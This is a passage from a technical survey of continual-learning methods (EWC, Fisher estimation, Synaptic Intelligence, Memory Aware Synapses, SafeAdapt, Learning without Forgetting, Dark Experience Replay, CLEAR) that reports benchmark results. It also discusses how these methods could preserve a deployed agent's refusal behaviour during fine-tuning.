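The formula is accurate only near the old weights. If the model above goes from refusing with probability 0.9 to 0.5, the estimated divergence is 0.22 and the true one is 0.37. The error can be much larger when the model starts out more confident. A refusal probability of 0.999 gives a Fisher value of about 0.001. The estimated divergence for a fall to 0.5 is then 0.024, while the true one is 0.69, nearly thirty times as large, so in this example the penalty badly underestimates the loss of a firmly learned behaviour.

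Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix causes a different error. The full matrix for a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, too many to store, so elastic weight consolidation treats the weights as independent. The penalty therefore ignores how changes to different weights combine, and it can permit harmful combinations while discouraging harmless ones. Suppose that an output depends on the sum of 100 weights. If training raises all of them by the same small amount, the changes add up, and the true divergence is 100 times the diagonal estimate. If training instead raises half of them and lowers the other half by that amount, the output does not change, but the penalty is the same as before.

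### Errors in the Fisher values

Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not explain in detail how to calculate the Fisher values, and later researchers have done it in several ways. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five of them. The exact method calculates a gradient for every possible label of each old example and multiplies its square by the probability the model gives that label. A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses only the correct label. Two popular software libraries take this shortcut and also add up the gradients of a whole batch of examples before squaring, so gradients of +1 and −1 cancel out even though the model's predictions for both examples depend on the weight.

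Van de Ven split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five tasks. The exact method reached 84.9% accuracy, the empirical Fisher 83.3% and the batch shortcut 83.4%, compared with 69.5% without a penalty. Even crude Fisher values therefore gave most of the improvement. But the best λ for one method could be orders of magnitude too large or too small for another, so copying a setting from another paper is risky. To save computation, van de Ven recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. Exact values computed from only 500 old examples gave 84.6% accuracy and took no more training time than the batch shortcut.

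The empirical Fisher can underestimate the importance of weights on examples that the network has learned well. A classifier's loss gradient depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is close to zero when the network is confident and right. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show that weights crucial to such answers can get almost no protection. In the example of the model that refuses with probability 0.999, the empirical Fisher value is about one in a million if refusing is correct. This is a thousand times smaller than the exact value, which was already too small to register a large change. Liu and Chang's remedy is to reverse the signs of the network's label scores when calculating importance, so that confident correct answers produce large gradients.

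*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) traces the problem to how the method combines examples. Each example counts according to the squared size of its loss gradient. Corrupted examples with a high loss can therefore dominate the importance scores, while examples that the network fits well barely count, even though the network can still forget them during later training. Dividing out this factor raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of objects, by 2.00 percentage points over the standard method (95% confidence interval: 0.93 to 3.07).

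A more accurate estimate of the Fisher information does not always improve results. Many training algorithms already keep a running average of each weight's squared gradients. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) used these averages in place of the Fisher values and got slightly better results in all three continual-learning setups it tested.

### Other ways to score importance

Several weight penalties have the same quadratic form as elastic weight consolidation and differ only in how they score importance.

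| Penalty | Importance of a weight | When to calculate it | Data required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain L2 | The same for every weight | Never | None |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Average squared derivative of the log-probability of an answer | After training on the old task | Old inputs, plus labels for the empirical version |
| Synaptic Intelligence | The weight's contribution to the fall in loss, divided by the square of the distance it moved | During training on the old task | Old inputs and labels |
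| Memory Aware Synapses | Average size of the effect that a small change in the weight has on the outputs | Any time after training | Any inputs, without labels |

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) starts from the fact that a small training step changes the loss by roughly the sum, over all weights, of the gradient times the change in the weight. A running total of this product for each weight therefore measures how much of the improvement came from that weight. With plain gradient descent, this total is proportional to the sum of the weight's squared updates, as *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) explains. If a weight moved by 2 and lowered the loss by 20, its importance is 20/2² = 5. The penalty is then 5Δ², which equals the ½ × 10 × Δ² that elastic weight consolidation would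 impose for a Fisher value of 10. If the loss is a parabola and the weights do not interact, the penalty reproduces the old loss exactly, whereas the empirical Fisher would be zero at the bottom of the same parabola.

Synaptic Intelligence did about as well as elastic weight consolidation on ten tasks of shuffled digits. Zenke and colleagues caution that random noise in the gradients usually inflates its importance scores. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Memory Aware Synapses* that when a developer starts from an existing model, some weights essential to the old task may hardly move while the developer is tracking them, so their scores will be too low.

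Memory Aware Synapses avoids this by examining the finished network. To reduce computation, Aljundi and colleagues combine the outputs into one number, the sum of their squares, and measure how sensitive it is to each weight. This sensitivity does not vanish when the network's answers are correct. Liu and Chang object that it can be high because of a label with a large negative score, even though that label's probability is practically zero and would stay there if the score changed somewhat.

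Because the method requires no labels, the developer can choose which behaviour to protect by choosing the inputs. Aljundi and colleagues trained a network on eight tasks, beginning with flower recognition, and calculated importance from images of a single kind of flower. After all eight tasks, the network had forgotten 2% on that kind and 8% on the whole flower dataset. Its accuracy on the last task was 84%, compared with 69% when the penalty protected everything, because more weights were free to change. The developer of a deployed agent could calculate importance from the prompts in a safety test. Importance scores based on the agent's daily traffic would mostly protect its responses to common requests and give little protection to its responses to rare, dangerous ones.

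### Limits on weights with a proof: CertAlign

None of these penalties guarantees that the old behaviour survives. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli (2026) propose CertAlign, a hard limit that confines training to a region of weights in which every policy provably keeps its behaviour on the old task. They tested it in Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. CertAlign was the only method in the comparison that preserved the old behaviour both provably and in practice, and the agent could still learn some of the new task.

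*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), by the same researchers, describes a closely related method in detail. The method starts by listing every state in which some action is unsafe, along with the safe actions there. An algorithm then searches for the largest box around the current weights, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, that it can certify as safe. To check a box, it passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one, a minimum above 3/4 guarantees that the most likely action is safe, because at least one safe action then has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe one has a probability below 1/4. Training on the new task proceeds as usual, except that after every step the algorithm moves any weight that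 has left the box back to the limit it crossed.

In a 4-by-4 version of Frozen Lake, the researchers moved the holes and trained the agent on the new map. On average over ten runs, the agent then avoided the holes on the old map in 10% of episodes after ordinary fine-tuning, 60% with elastic weight consolidation and 100% with SafeAdapt. It never reached the old map's goal after ordinary fine-tuning, but did so in 30% of episodes with elastic weight consolidation and 90% with SafeAdapt. All three versions mastered the new map. On an 8-by-8 map, the SafeAdapt agent remained perfectly safe but did somewhat worse on the new task. SafeAdapt guarantees safety but not skill, and in a second game, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, the agent's score on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91 with SafeAdapt, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

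SafeAdapt's proof requires a finite list of states, a correct label for every unsafe action and an agent that always takes its most likely action. A language model has too many possible inputs to list, and it usually samples its next token, so it could take an unsafe action even when a safe one is most likely. The guaranteed ranges also become looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box the algorithm can certify and leaves less room for learning.

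## How much forgetting each penalty prevented in image-classification tests

Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups tested output penalties and weight penalties on the same sequences of image-classification tasks. The same penalty prevented nearly all forgetting in some tests and almost none in others. The results depended most on whether the network had to work out which task an image belonged to.

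### One test in three versions

In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) divided MNIST's handwritten digits into five tasks: telling 0 from 1, 2 from 3, 4 from 5, 6 from 7, and 8 from 9. They trained a small network on the five tasks in turn and ran the experiment under three sets of rules.

In task-incremental learning, the tester tells the network which pair a digit comes from, so the network only has to choose between two answers, such as 6 and 7. In domain-incremental learning, the network is not told the pair but does not need to know it, because in every task it only has to say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which amounts to saying whether it is even or odd. In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among all ten digits, so it must in effect infer the task as well.

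The table gives the average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of training. The replay method trains a second network to generate imitations of the old digits.

| Method | Task given | Task not needed | Task inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.1% | 65.4% | 20.0% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6% | 71.5% | 23.9% |
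| Replay of generated digits | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

When the network was given the task each image came from, every penalty closed more than nine-tenths of the accuracy gap between training with no protection against forgetting and training on all the tasks together. When the network had to classify digits as even or odd without this information, elastic weight consolidation closed about an eighth of the gap and Learning without Forgetting closed just under a third. When it had to identify the digit itself, the weight penalties closed none of the gap. A network that labels every image as an 8 or a 9 scores 20%, because it gets only the last of the five tasks right.

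A language model uses the same vocabulary for every task and usually isn't told which task it faces, so the even-or-odd version is closest to its situation. Van de Ven and Tolias give the similar example of an agent that must survive in several environments without having to identify them. Results for this version varied a good deal with the data. In a second test, on ten tasks of shuffled digits like those of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, the network had to name the digit without being told which shuffle had been applied. Elastic weight consolidation scored 94.3%, close to the 97.6% of joint training and well above the 78.5% of an unprotected network.

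Learning without Forgetting scored only 72.6% on the shuffled digits, worse than no protection. Van de Ven and Tolias suggest that the shuffles left the old and new images with nothing in common, so the old network's outputs on the new images were useless as a record of what it had learned. The strength of the penalty may also have lowered the score. They set it by a formula instead of tuning it, and by the tenth task the penalty made up nine-tenths of the loss.

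### Why the penalties fail when the network must infer the task

A classifier's output probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of one label lowers the total for the others. While the network learns 2s and 3s, the correct answer is never 0 or 1, so every training step tends to raise the scores of the new labels and lower those of the old ones. This strongly biases the network towards the latest task.

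The second cause is that the network never trains on the old and new classes together. No batch of training images contains both a 1 and a 7, so the loss never rewards features that distinguish them. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls this inter-task confusion. A network could retain everything it learned about each pair of digits and still be unable to tell a 1 from a 7.

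De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, explain why a weight penalty cannot cancel the pressure against old labels. At any given setting of the weights, the penalty pulls in the same direction for every image. The pressure against the old labels differs from image to image, so the penalty can offset only its average. To test whether a better measure of importance would solve the problem, they trained a network small enough to use the full Fisher matrix instead of its diagonal. The combined loss on old and new digits fell and then rose, as it did with the diagonal penalty.

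An output penalty conflicts with the correct labels for new classes. Suppose a network has learned 0 and 1, and gives an image of a 2 probabilities of 0.7 for "0" and 0.3 for "1". When it then learns 2s and 3s, the correct label assigns a probability of 1 to "2". In van de Ven and Tolias's version of the penalty, the target for the same image is still 0.7 and 0.3, with zero for the new labels. With equal weight on the two parts of the loss, and ignoring temperature, the best compromise is 0.35 for "0", 0.15 for "1" and 0.5 for "2". The network becomes less certain about 2s, but it has no real 0s from which to learn the difference.

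*A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (Smith, Tian and colleagues, 2022) shows how much competition between labels can affect accuracy. The researchers divided CIFAR-100's small photographs into ten tasks of ten classes and had the network choose among all the classes it had seen so far. With elastic weight consolidation and an output penalty, it reached 7.3% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 22.7% when each label had its own yes-or-no probability and the probabilities no longer had to sum to one. With separate probabilities but no output penalty, it was only 7.7%. Joint training reached 56.2%, so separate probabilities and the output penalty together still left most of the gap.

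A deployed agent could have the same difficulty. Suppose it learns from its users to comply with a new kind of request, and its training includes none of the requests it used to refuse. A penalty may preserve the refusals, but the new training has no examples that show how to distinguish requests the agent should refuse from those it should comply with.

### Ten tasks on Tiny ImageNet

De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, ran a broader comparison on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They divided the classes into ten tasks of 20 and always told the network which task an image came from, so random guessing would score 5%. They measured forgetting on each task from when the network had just learned it.

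| Method | Final average accuracy | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 21.3% | 26.9 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 33.9% | 15.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 41.9% | 3.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 42.4% | 7.5 |
| Encoder-based lifelong learning | 45.3% | 1.4 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 46.9% | 1.6 |
| iCaRL | 47.3% | −1.1 |
| PackNet | 49.1% | 0.0 |
| Joint training | 55.7% | – |

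iCaRL stores some old images, here 4,500 of the 80,000 used for training, and combines replay with an output penalty. Its forgetting is negative because accuracy on some earlier tasks rose as the network learned later ones. PackNet reserves a share of the weights for each task and then freezes them. This rules out forgetting, but PackNet has to know the task in order to select the right weights, and it eventually runs out of free ones.

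Elastic weight consolidation prevented 72% of the forgetting that fine-tuning caused, Learning without Forgetting prevented 89%, and Memory Aware Synapses prevented 94%. Learning without Forgetting still had slightly lower final accuracy than elastic weight consolidation because it learned the new tasks less well. Its accuracy on a freshly learned task was roughly 45%, compared with roughly 50% for elastic weight consolidation, estimated by adding the forgetting back to the final accuracy.

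These figures also depend on how De Lange and colleagues set the strength of each penalty. For every new task, they first fine-tuned a copy of the network with no protection against forgetting, to see what accuracy it could reach. They then trained the real network with a very strong penalty, halving the strength and trying again whenever its accuracy on the new task was more than a fifth below the copy's. This procedure uses no old data and guarantees a minimum of new learning, whereas a developer concerned mainly with safety would want to guarantee a minimum of retention, which requires testing the old behaviour.

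### Wider networks and unrelated tasks

De Lange and colleagues repeated the Tiny ImageNet experiment with networks of other shapes, and the order of the methods changed.

| Network | Weights | Elastic weight consolidation | Memory Aware Synapses | Learning without Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 million | 45.1% | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| Base | 3.5 million | 42.4% | 46.9% | 41.9% |
| Wide | 9.0 million | 31.1% | 45.1% | 46.8% |
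| Deep | 6.6 million | 29.1% | 33.6% | 32.3% |

Elastic weight consolidation had the highest score of the three in the small network and by far the lowest in the wide one. The wide-network result is more reliable. When De Lange and colleagues presented the tasks in two other orders, elastic weight consolidation again scored only 28–30% in the wide network, against 43–44% for Learning without Forgetting, but its lead over Learning without Forgetting in the small network disappeared in both orders. Overfitting may explain part of its lower score in the wide network, where adding weight decay raised the score from 31.1% to 37.5%. Nine million weights is tiny compared with language models, and the experiment gives no basis for extending the trend to them.

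The survey also supports Oren and Wolf's later finding that dropout harms Learning without Forgetting. In the small network, dropout lowered the method's accuracy from 44.1% to 31.6% and raised forgetting from about zero to 18 points.

Tiny ImageNet favours penalties in one respect, because its tasks are equal in size and draw their classes at random from one collection. De Lange and colleagues therefore also tested two less uniform sequences, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. One consisted of ten groups of living things, ranging from 5 classes and about 600 training images to 314 classes and 66,000 images. The other consisted of eight separate datasets, covering flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft, human actions, letters and house numbers.

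On the eight datasets, average final accuracy was 30.6% with Learning without Forgetting, 42.0% with elastic weight consolidation and 45.7% with Memory Aware Synapses. PackNet reached 64.9%, about 19 points above the best penalty. With Learning without Forgetting, the network forgot most when it learned the house numbers, which look nothing like flowers or birds. This fits the method's poor result on shuffled digits, where old and new inputs were also unrelated. Networks trained with weight penalties forgot less, perhaps because these penalties do not use the new images to measure change, but they also did worse than on similar tasks.

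With the weight penalties, accuracy on the first four groups in the sequence of living things dipped noticeably when the network learned the fifth and smallest, an easy set of five kinds of fungi. De Lange and colleagues think the network overfitted to so few images and classes. The number of examples in an update is therefore a poor guide to how much old behaviour the update can disturb.

### Penalties compared with stored examples

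Masana and colleagues tested the same kinds of penalty on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes each, both when the model was told which task an image belonged to and when it had to infer the task. They also added a memory of 2,000 images from earlier tasks, 4% of the full training set. The table shows average accuracy after the tenth task.

| Method | Task given | Task inferred | Task inferred, with 2,000 stored images |
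|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.3% | 10.1% | 37.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 56.7% | 13.1% | 28.1% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 53.1% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 58.6% | 13.9% | 18.9% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 76.6% | 30.2% | 30.8% |

The output penalty did much better than the weight penalties in both settings, as it had on split MNIST. All the images came from one collection, which again favoured the output penalty. Its 30.2% accuracy in the class-incremental test shows that an output penalty does not always fail there as completely as a weight penalty, though its accuracy fell by more than half when the network had to infer the task.

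The stored images helped an unprotected network more than any penalty did. Using a penalty as well made the result worse, probably because the images already limited forgetting while the penalty still held back new learning. However, on photographs of 1,000 people's faces, elastic weight consolidation did better than fine-tuning when both used stored images. When Masana and colleagues used six unrelated datasets as the tasks, no method clearly beat fine-tuning with five stored images per class.

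### Plain L2 and pretrained networks

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that L2, which penalizes changes to all weights equally, kept a network from learning its second task properly. Smith and colleagues found that whether this happens depends on where training starts. They compared L2 with elastic weight consolidation in the CIFAR-100 test described above, using separate yes-or-no probabilities and adding each weight penalty to an output penalty.

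| Penalties | Starting from random weights | Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Output penalty only | 25.2% | 26.6% |
| Output penalty and elastic weight consolidation | 22.7% | 31.1% |
| Output penalty and L2 | 21.6% | 35.6% |

When networks started from random weights, both weight penalties reduced forgetting but impaired new learning so much that overall accuracy fell. A pretrained network already computes features that suit the new tasks, so its weights need to change less and the penalties interfere less with learning. Pretrained networks reached higher final accuracy because they learned new tasks better, not because they forgot less. When the networks were told which task each image came from, forgetting with L2 was about 15 points with or without pretraining, and forgetting with elastic weight consolidation rose from 8 points without pretraining to 12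 with it.

L2 had a larger advantage on ImageNet-R's artistic renderings, which Smith and colleagues divided into ten tasks. They used a pretrained vision transformer and trained only the matrices that control attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of an image. L2 alone reached 76.1% accuracy, one point below joint training. An output penalty reached 66.7%, and elastic weight consolidation reached 64.7%.

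The difference in score partly reflects when each penalty took effect, so it does not mean that equal weighting measures importance better than the Fisher information. Smith and colleagues point out that L2 can protect the pretrained weights from the first task onwards, whereas elastic weight consolidation needs Fisher values from an earlier task and so started only with the second in their experiment. Li and Hoiem also started from pretrained networks but found plain L2 worse than their output penalty, so pretraining alone does not determine how the methods rank. Because a deployed agent also starts from a pretrained model, Smith and colleagues' result is still a reason to try the simplest weight penalty before a more elaborate one.

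### Weaknesses of the tests

De Lange and colleagues report that in 2018 Sebastian Farquhar and Yarin Gal criticized the common practice of testing methods on tasks made by shuffling the pixels of a single dataset. Farquhar and Gal also stressed that telling the network which task it faces, and giving each task its own output layer, hides how hard the problem is. De Lange and colleagues agreed with the second point but kept that setting because it let them compare existing methods without major changes.

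Some tests are so easy that networks forget little even without a penalty. On split MNIST, with the task identified for each image, de Haan and colleagues' network scored 98.1% without a penalty and 97.2% with elastic weight consolidation. Van de Ven and Tolias's earlier network scored 87.2% without a penalty, so the apparent benefit of a penalty on this test depends heavily on how researchers train the network without one.

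Researchers often choose λ by trying many values and keeping the one that works best on held-out examples from all the tasks, including old tasks whose data the method supposedly no longer has. De Lange and colleagues warn that this can give results too good to reproduce in real use. Their own procedure avoids this, and they think Memory Aware Synapses led in their comparison because it was less sensitive to the choice of settings than the other weight penalties. An agent's developer will often still have the old tests and can tune on them, but those tests then no longer give independent evidence that the penalty works.

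A method can look worse than it is if researchers try too narrow a range of values for λ, the strength of the penalty. Several groups, including Yen-Chang Hsu and colleagues in 2018, reported poor results for elastic weight consolidation on split MNIST, even when the network was told which task each image came from. Van de Ven and Tolias got good results by using values of λ several orders of magnitude larger than usual. The method multiplies the penalty on each weight by a Fisher value, which estimates how much that weight matters to earlier tasks. Telling two digits apart is so easy that these values end up tiny, and λ has to be very large to compensate.

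All these comparisons also assume that one task ends before the next begins. Elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting depend on this because the developer saves the reference model or calculates the Fisher values at the end of a task. Van de Ven and Tolias note that their three settings no longer apply if tasks blend into one another, and that learning may then be much harder. An agent that learns from its users gets a continuous stream of mixed requests. Its developer can impose boundaries, as Cursor does by releasing a new version every five hours, but these may not match changes in what the agent is learning.

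### Comparisons from 2026

Newer studies have rerun several of these methods, though still on image tasks and with fairly small networks. In all of them, ordinary weight penalties still failed class-incremental tests. On split MNIST, De Haan and colleagues report scores of 19.8% for elastic weight consolidation, 19.3% without protection and 71.1% for a replay method with only 200 stored examples. The corresponding scores were 20.9%, 19.6% and 62.3% on a similar division of CIFAR-10, and 4.6%, 3.8% and 10.5% on Tiny ImageNet. In the last two tests, the images first passed through a frozen pretrained network, so poor features cannot explain the penalty's failure.

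Memory Aware Synapses has also kept its lead over elastic weight consolidation in most comparisons. On CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks, Liu and Chang measured 23.4% for Memory Aware Synapses and 10.6% for elastic weight consolidation. Neither elastic weight consolidation nor Learning without Forgetting was consistently better than the other, and their order depended on the width of the network and the similarity of the tasks.

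Two of the new studies also weaken the older conclusion that class-incremental learning requires replay. De Haan and colleagues turned the weight penalty into a signal that acts on the network's units separately for each image, so it can counteract the pressure on old labels. This method reached 51.4% on split MNIST without storing old images. At each training step, it has to run the network repeatedly until the network's activity settles, which makes it too slow for large models.

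Liu and Chang's reversal of the label scores changes only the importance values, not the quadratic penalty. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet split into ten equal tasks, the reversal raised accuracy from 10.6% to 35.0%. In another version, where the network learned 50 classes together and then the other 50 in ten groups of five, it raised accuracy from 5.8% to 58.9%. A network frozen after the first 50 classes could have scored at most 50%, so the penalty cannot have worked merely by freezing the network.

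This result seems to conflict with de Haan and colleagues' argument that better importance scores cannot make a weight penalty effective. The conflict may arise because even the full Fisher matrix has very small entries when the network is sure of its answers, a weakness that Liu and Chang's change removes. De Haan and colleagues also tested the full matrix on only two tasks, with a very small network. A weight penalty can evidently do much better in this setting than the older comparisons suggested, though no study has yet brought its performance close to that of joint training on tasks of equal size.

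A test by Hess and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many stored examples replay needs to outperform an output penalty. The test split a dataset into four random parts and compared only the networks' features. Learning without Forgetting did about as well as replay with 15% of the earlier images. Replay with 3% did not consistently match the saved network copies, while replay with 30% did better than the copies and closed about half the gap between them and a network trained on all the data so far.

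## Which inputs the old and new models are compared on

An output penalty protects a model's answers only on the inputs where the old and new models are compared, and on other inputs whose answers depend on the same weights in a similar way. Learning without Forgetting showed this limit when the new images did not resemble the old ones. The limit matters more for a language model, because a developer may train it on a narrow kind of prompt and care about its behaviour on a very different kind.

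### Mathematics training and refusals

Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics questions and adds a KL penalty toward the released version, computed on the same questions. The model has two weights, u and v. Its answers to mathematics questions depend only on u + v, and its log-odds of refusing a harmful request are u − v. If u falls by 1.1 and v rises by 1.1, their sum does not change, so every answer to a mathematics question keeps its old probability and the penalty is zero. But the log-odds of refusing fall by 2.2, lowering the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.5. On harmful requests, KL(reference‖new) is now 0.37. Raising the penalty's coefficient λ would not help, because it multiplies a penalty of zero.

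In a model this simple, training on mathematics questions alone would never move the weights in that direction. In a real network, a vast number of weight changes leave the mathematics answers the same, and noise or other training data can cause the weights to drift in these ways. Training can also change the answers and later restore them with different weights.

Including harmful requests in the comparison helps in proportion to their share of the prompts. If they make up one prompt in a thousand, the fall from 0.9 to 0.5 adds only 0.00037 to the average penalty. If the developer reserves 5% of the prompts for them, it adds 0.0185, fifty times as much. The developer therefore has to choose the inputs deliberately, most simply by storing some old ones.

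### Dark Experience Replay

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, start from the penalty they would ideally use, the KL divergence between old and new outputs averaged over all the old data. Since the old data are mostly gone, their method, Dark Experience Replay, keeps a small memory of old inputs. With each input it stores the scores that the network gave to every label, before the network converted them into probabilities. The loss is

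total loss = L_new + α · average of ‖z − h(x)‖²

where x is a stored input, z is the list of scores recorded for it and h(x) is the current network's list. Comparing scores instead of probabilities preserves differences that disappear when one label's probability is close to 1. A second version, DER++, also stores the correct labels and adds an ordinary classification loss on them, with its own weight β. Setting α and β both to 0.5 worked reliably.

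The memory has a fixed size and fills by reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in it. The method records the scores when an example first enters the memory, so it does not need marked boundaries between tasks. The reference is therefore a mixture of the network's outputs at many moments, including some when it was only half trained, rather than the outputs of a single frozen model. The developer of a deployed agent could instead run the approved version on a chosen set of prompts and record all its outputs at once.

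Buzzega and colleagues compared the method with ordinary replay, which stores inputs with their correct labels. One test used CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, and the network had to choose among all the classes. The other used 20 tasks of shuffled digits. The table gives average accuracy after the last task, and the memory sizes are totals for the whole sequence.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 200 stored | CIFAR-10, 5,120 stored | Shuffled digits, 200 stored | Shuffled digits, 5,120 stored |
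|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 44.8% | 82.5% | 72.4% | 89.9% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 61.9% | 83.8% | 81.7% | 91.7% |
| DER++ | 64.9% | 85.2% | 83.6% | 92.3% |

An unprotected network scored 19.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on the shuffled digits, compared with 92.2% and 94.3% for joint training. Neither Learning without Forgetting nor a version of elastic weight consolidation improved on the unprotected network on CIFAR-10. Recording the old outputs helped most when the memory was small. With 200 labelled images in memory, it added 17 percentage points to ordinary replay on CIFAR-10, but with 5,120 it added little more than one.

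Two hundred stored images were far too few for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. When the network had to infer the task, Dark Experience Replay scored 11.9%, compared with 7.9% with no protection against forgetting and 60.0% with joint training. Even with 5,120 images, DER++ reached only 39.0%. So the number of examples a developer needs depends on how varied the old behaviour is.

Buzzega and colleagues also built a stream without clear tasks, in which the network saw two digits at a time, rotated by a slowly increasing angle. This test is closer than most in continual learning to the situation of an agent whose users' requests change gradually. With the smallest memory they tried, ordinary replay scored 49.3% and Dark Experience Replay scored 55.2%. With the largest, the scores were 75.2% and 76.0%. Researchers have since applied Dark Experience Replay to refusals in language models.

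### Penalties on a few remembered points

Benjamin and colleagues earlier proposed a similar penalty on the distance between a network's old and new outputs on stored examples. They trained a network on eight tasks of shuffled digits, keeping 1,024 examples in total and recording the outputs at the end of each task. The network retained the first task better than one that retrained on the same 1,024 examples with their labels, perhaps because retraining overfits such a small set. The penalty also did better than elastic weight consolidation but worse than Synaptic Intelligence. Benjamin and colleagues tuned their own penalty for this test but used published settings for those two methods, so the result is weak evidence of which approach is best when tuned.

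Storing examples doesn't have to take more memory than using a weight penalty. For the network in this test, elastic weight consolidation has to store about 1.15 million extra numbers, the same as the number of pixels in 1,465 of the digit images.

When Buzzega and colleagues tested Benjamin and colleagues' penalty on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 30.9% with 200 images in memory to 19.7% with 5,120. They suggest the drop is linked to how sensitive the network's loss had become to small weight changes, but did not establish the cause. On the shuffled digits, the same penalty reached 90.9% with the larger memory, slightly above ordinary replay. Choosing the right inputs is evidently not enough if the method compares or records the outputs badly.

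Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, studied which examples to store. Their method keeps those to which the network's answer is least certain. For a yes-or-no question answered "yes" with probability p, the score is p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5. These examples lie near the boundary between one answer and the other, so a small shift in the boundary changes them first. The penalty on the stored points also takes into account how their outputs tend to change together:

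penalty = ½τ · (m − m_old)ᵀ K⁻¹ (m − m_old)

Here m lists the current outputs on the stored examples of one old task, m_old lists the recorded outputs, τ sets the penalty's strength, and the matrix K describes how strongly the outputs on each pair of examples are linked. The method sums this penalty over the old tasks. If K is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to a plain squared distance.

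Pan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 followed by five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100, and told the network which task each image came from. With ten stored examples per task, average accuracy was 70% when the method chose the examples and 45% when they were drawn at random. The choice mattered much less with more examples. On ten tasks of shuffled digits with 200 examples each, accuracy was 94.9% with chosen examples and 94.6% with random ones. The matrix K helped on the digits but made no significant difference on the photographs.

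Applied to refusals, this rule would fill the memory with borderline requests. A request that the model refuses half the time scores 0.25, while one that it refuses with probability 0.999 scores 0.001. This is a sensible use of a small memory if preserving the model's answers to borderline requests also preserves its answers to clear ones. The image tests support this assumption only for images of the same kind as the stored ones, so a developer would have reason to store some clear cases too. Pan and colleagues advise against using such methods for mission-critical problems until they have theoretical guarantees.

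### Generated inputs

A developer who cannot keep old data can train a second network, a generator, to produce similar data. Van de Ven and Tolias did this with good results on split MNIST, but digits are easy to imitate, and the method protects against forgetting only on inputs the generator reproduces.

Before the new training begins, the developer can have the reference language model write the text used for the comparison and record the model's output probabilities as it writes. But this text will include few or no examples of situations that the reference model rarely produces. If only one sample in 100,000 contains a request for help with a weapon, a collection of 10,000 samples will probably contain none. To cover rare behaviour, the developer still has to supply the prompts, though the reference model can write the responses.

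### Stored experience in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the inputs are the states an agent encounters, which depend on its actions. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEAR, a method that stores stretches of the agent's past play. Each training batch is half new data and half stored play. Because an older policy chose the stored actions, the algorithm reweights each one by how likely the current policy would be to choose it.

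CLEAR also adds two penalties on the stored states. The first, known as behaviour cloning, is KL(old‖new) between the action probabilities recorded at the time and the current ones. Rolnick and colleagues chose this direction because it keeps the new policy from giving zero probability to any action the old one might have taken. The second is the squared change in the agent's estimate of its future reward.

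The method was tested on three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds. The agent cycled through the tasks repeatedly. The table shows the average reward over all of training, so slow learning and forgetting both lower the score.

| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting in rooms | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no protection | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
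| Replay without cloning | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| All tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |

Replay alone produced about four-fifths or more of CLEAR's improvement on each task. The stored play still gave the agent rewards from the old tasks, so the penalties only had to add to that. A memory of 5 million frames, out of the 900 million the agent had seen, worked almost as well as one of 450 million, though some forgetting returned. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR did significantly better than elastic weight consolidation, without being told when the game changed.

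As in Dark Experience Replay, the recorded policies come from many points in training. Rolnick and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the memory gradually fills with better policies and the penalty pulls the agent toward them. But if the agent's behaviour were slowly getting worse in a way that its rewards do not measure, the memory would gradually fill with the worse behaviour too.

### The agent's own states or the reference's states

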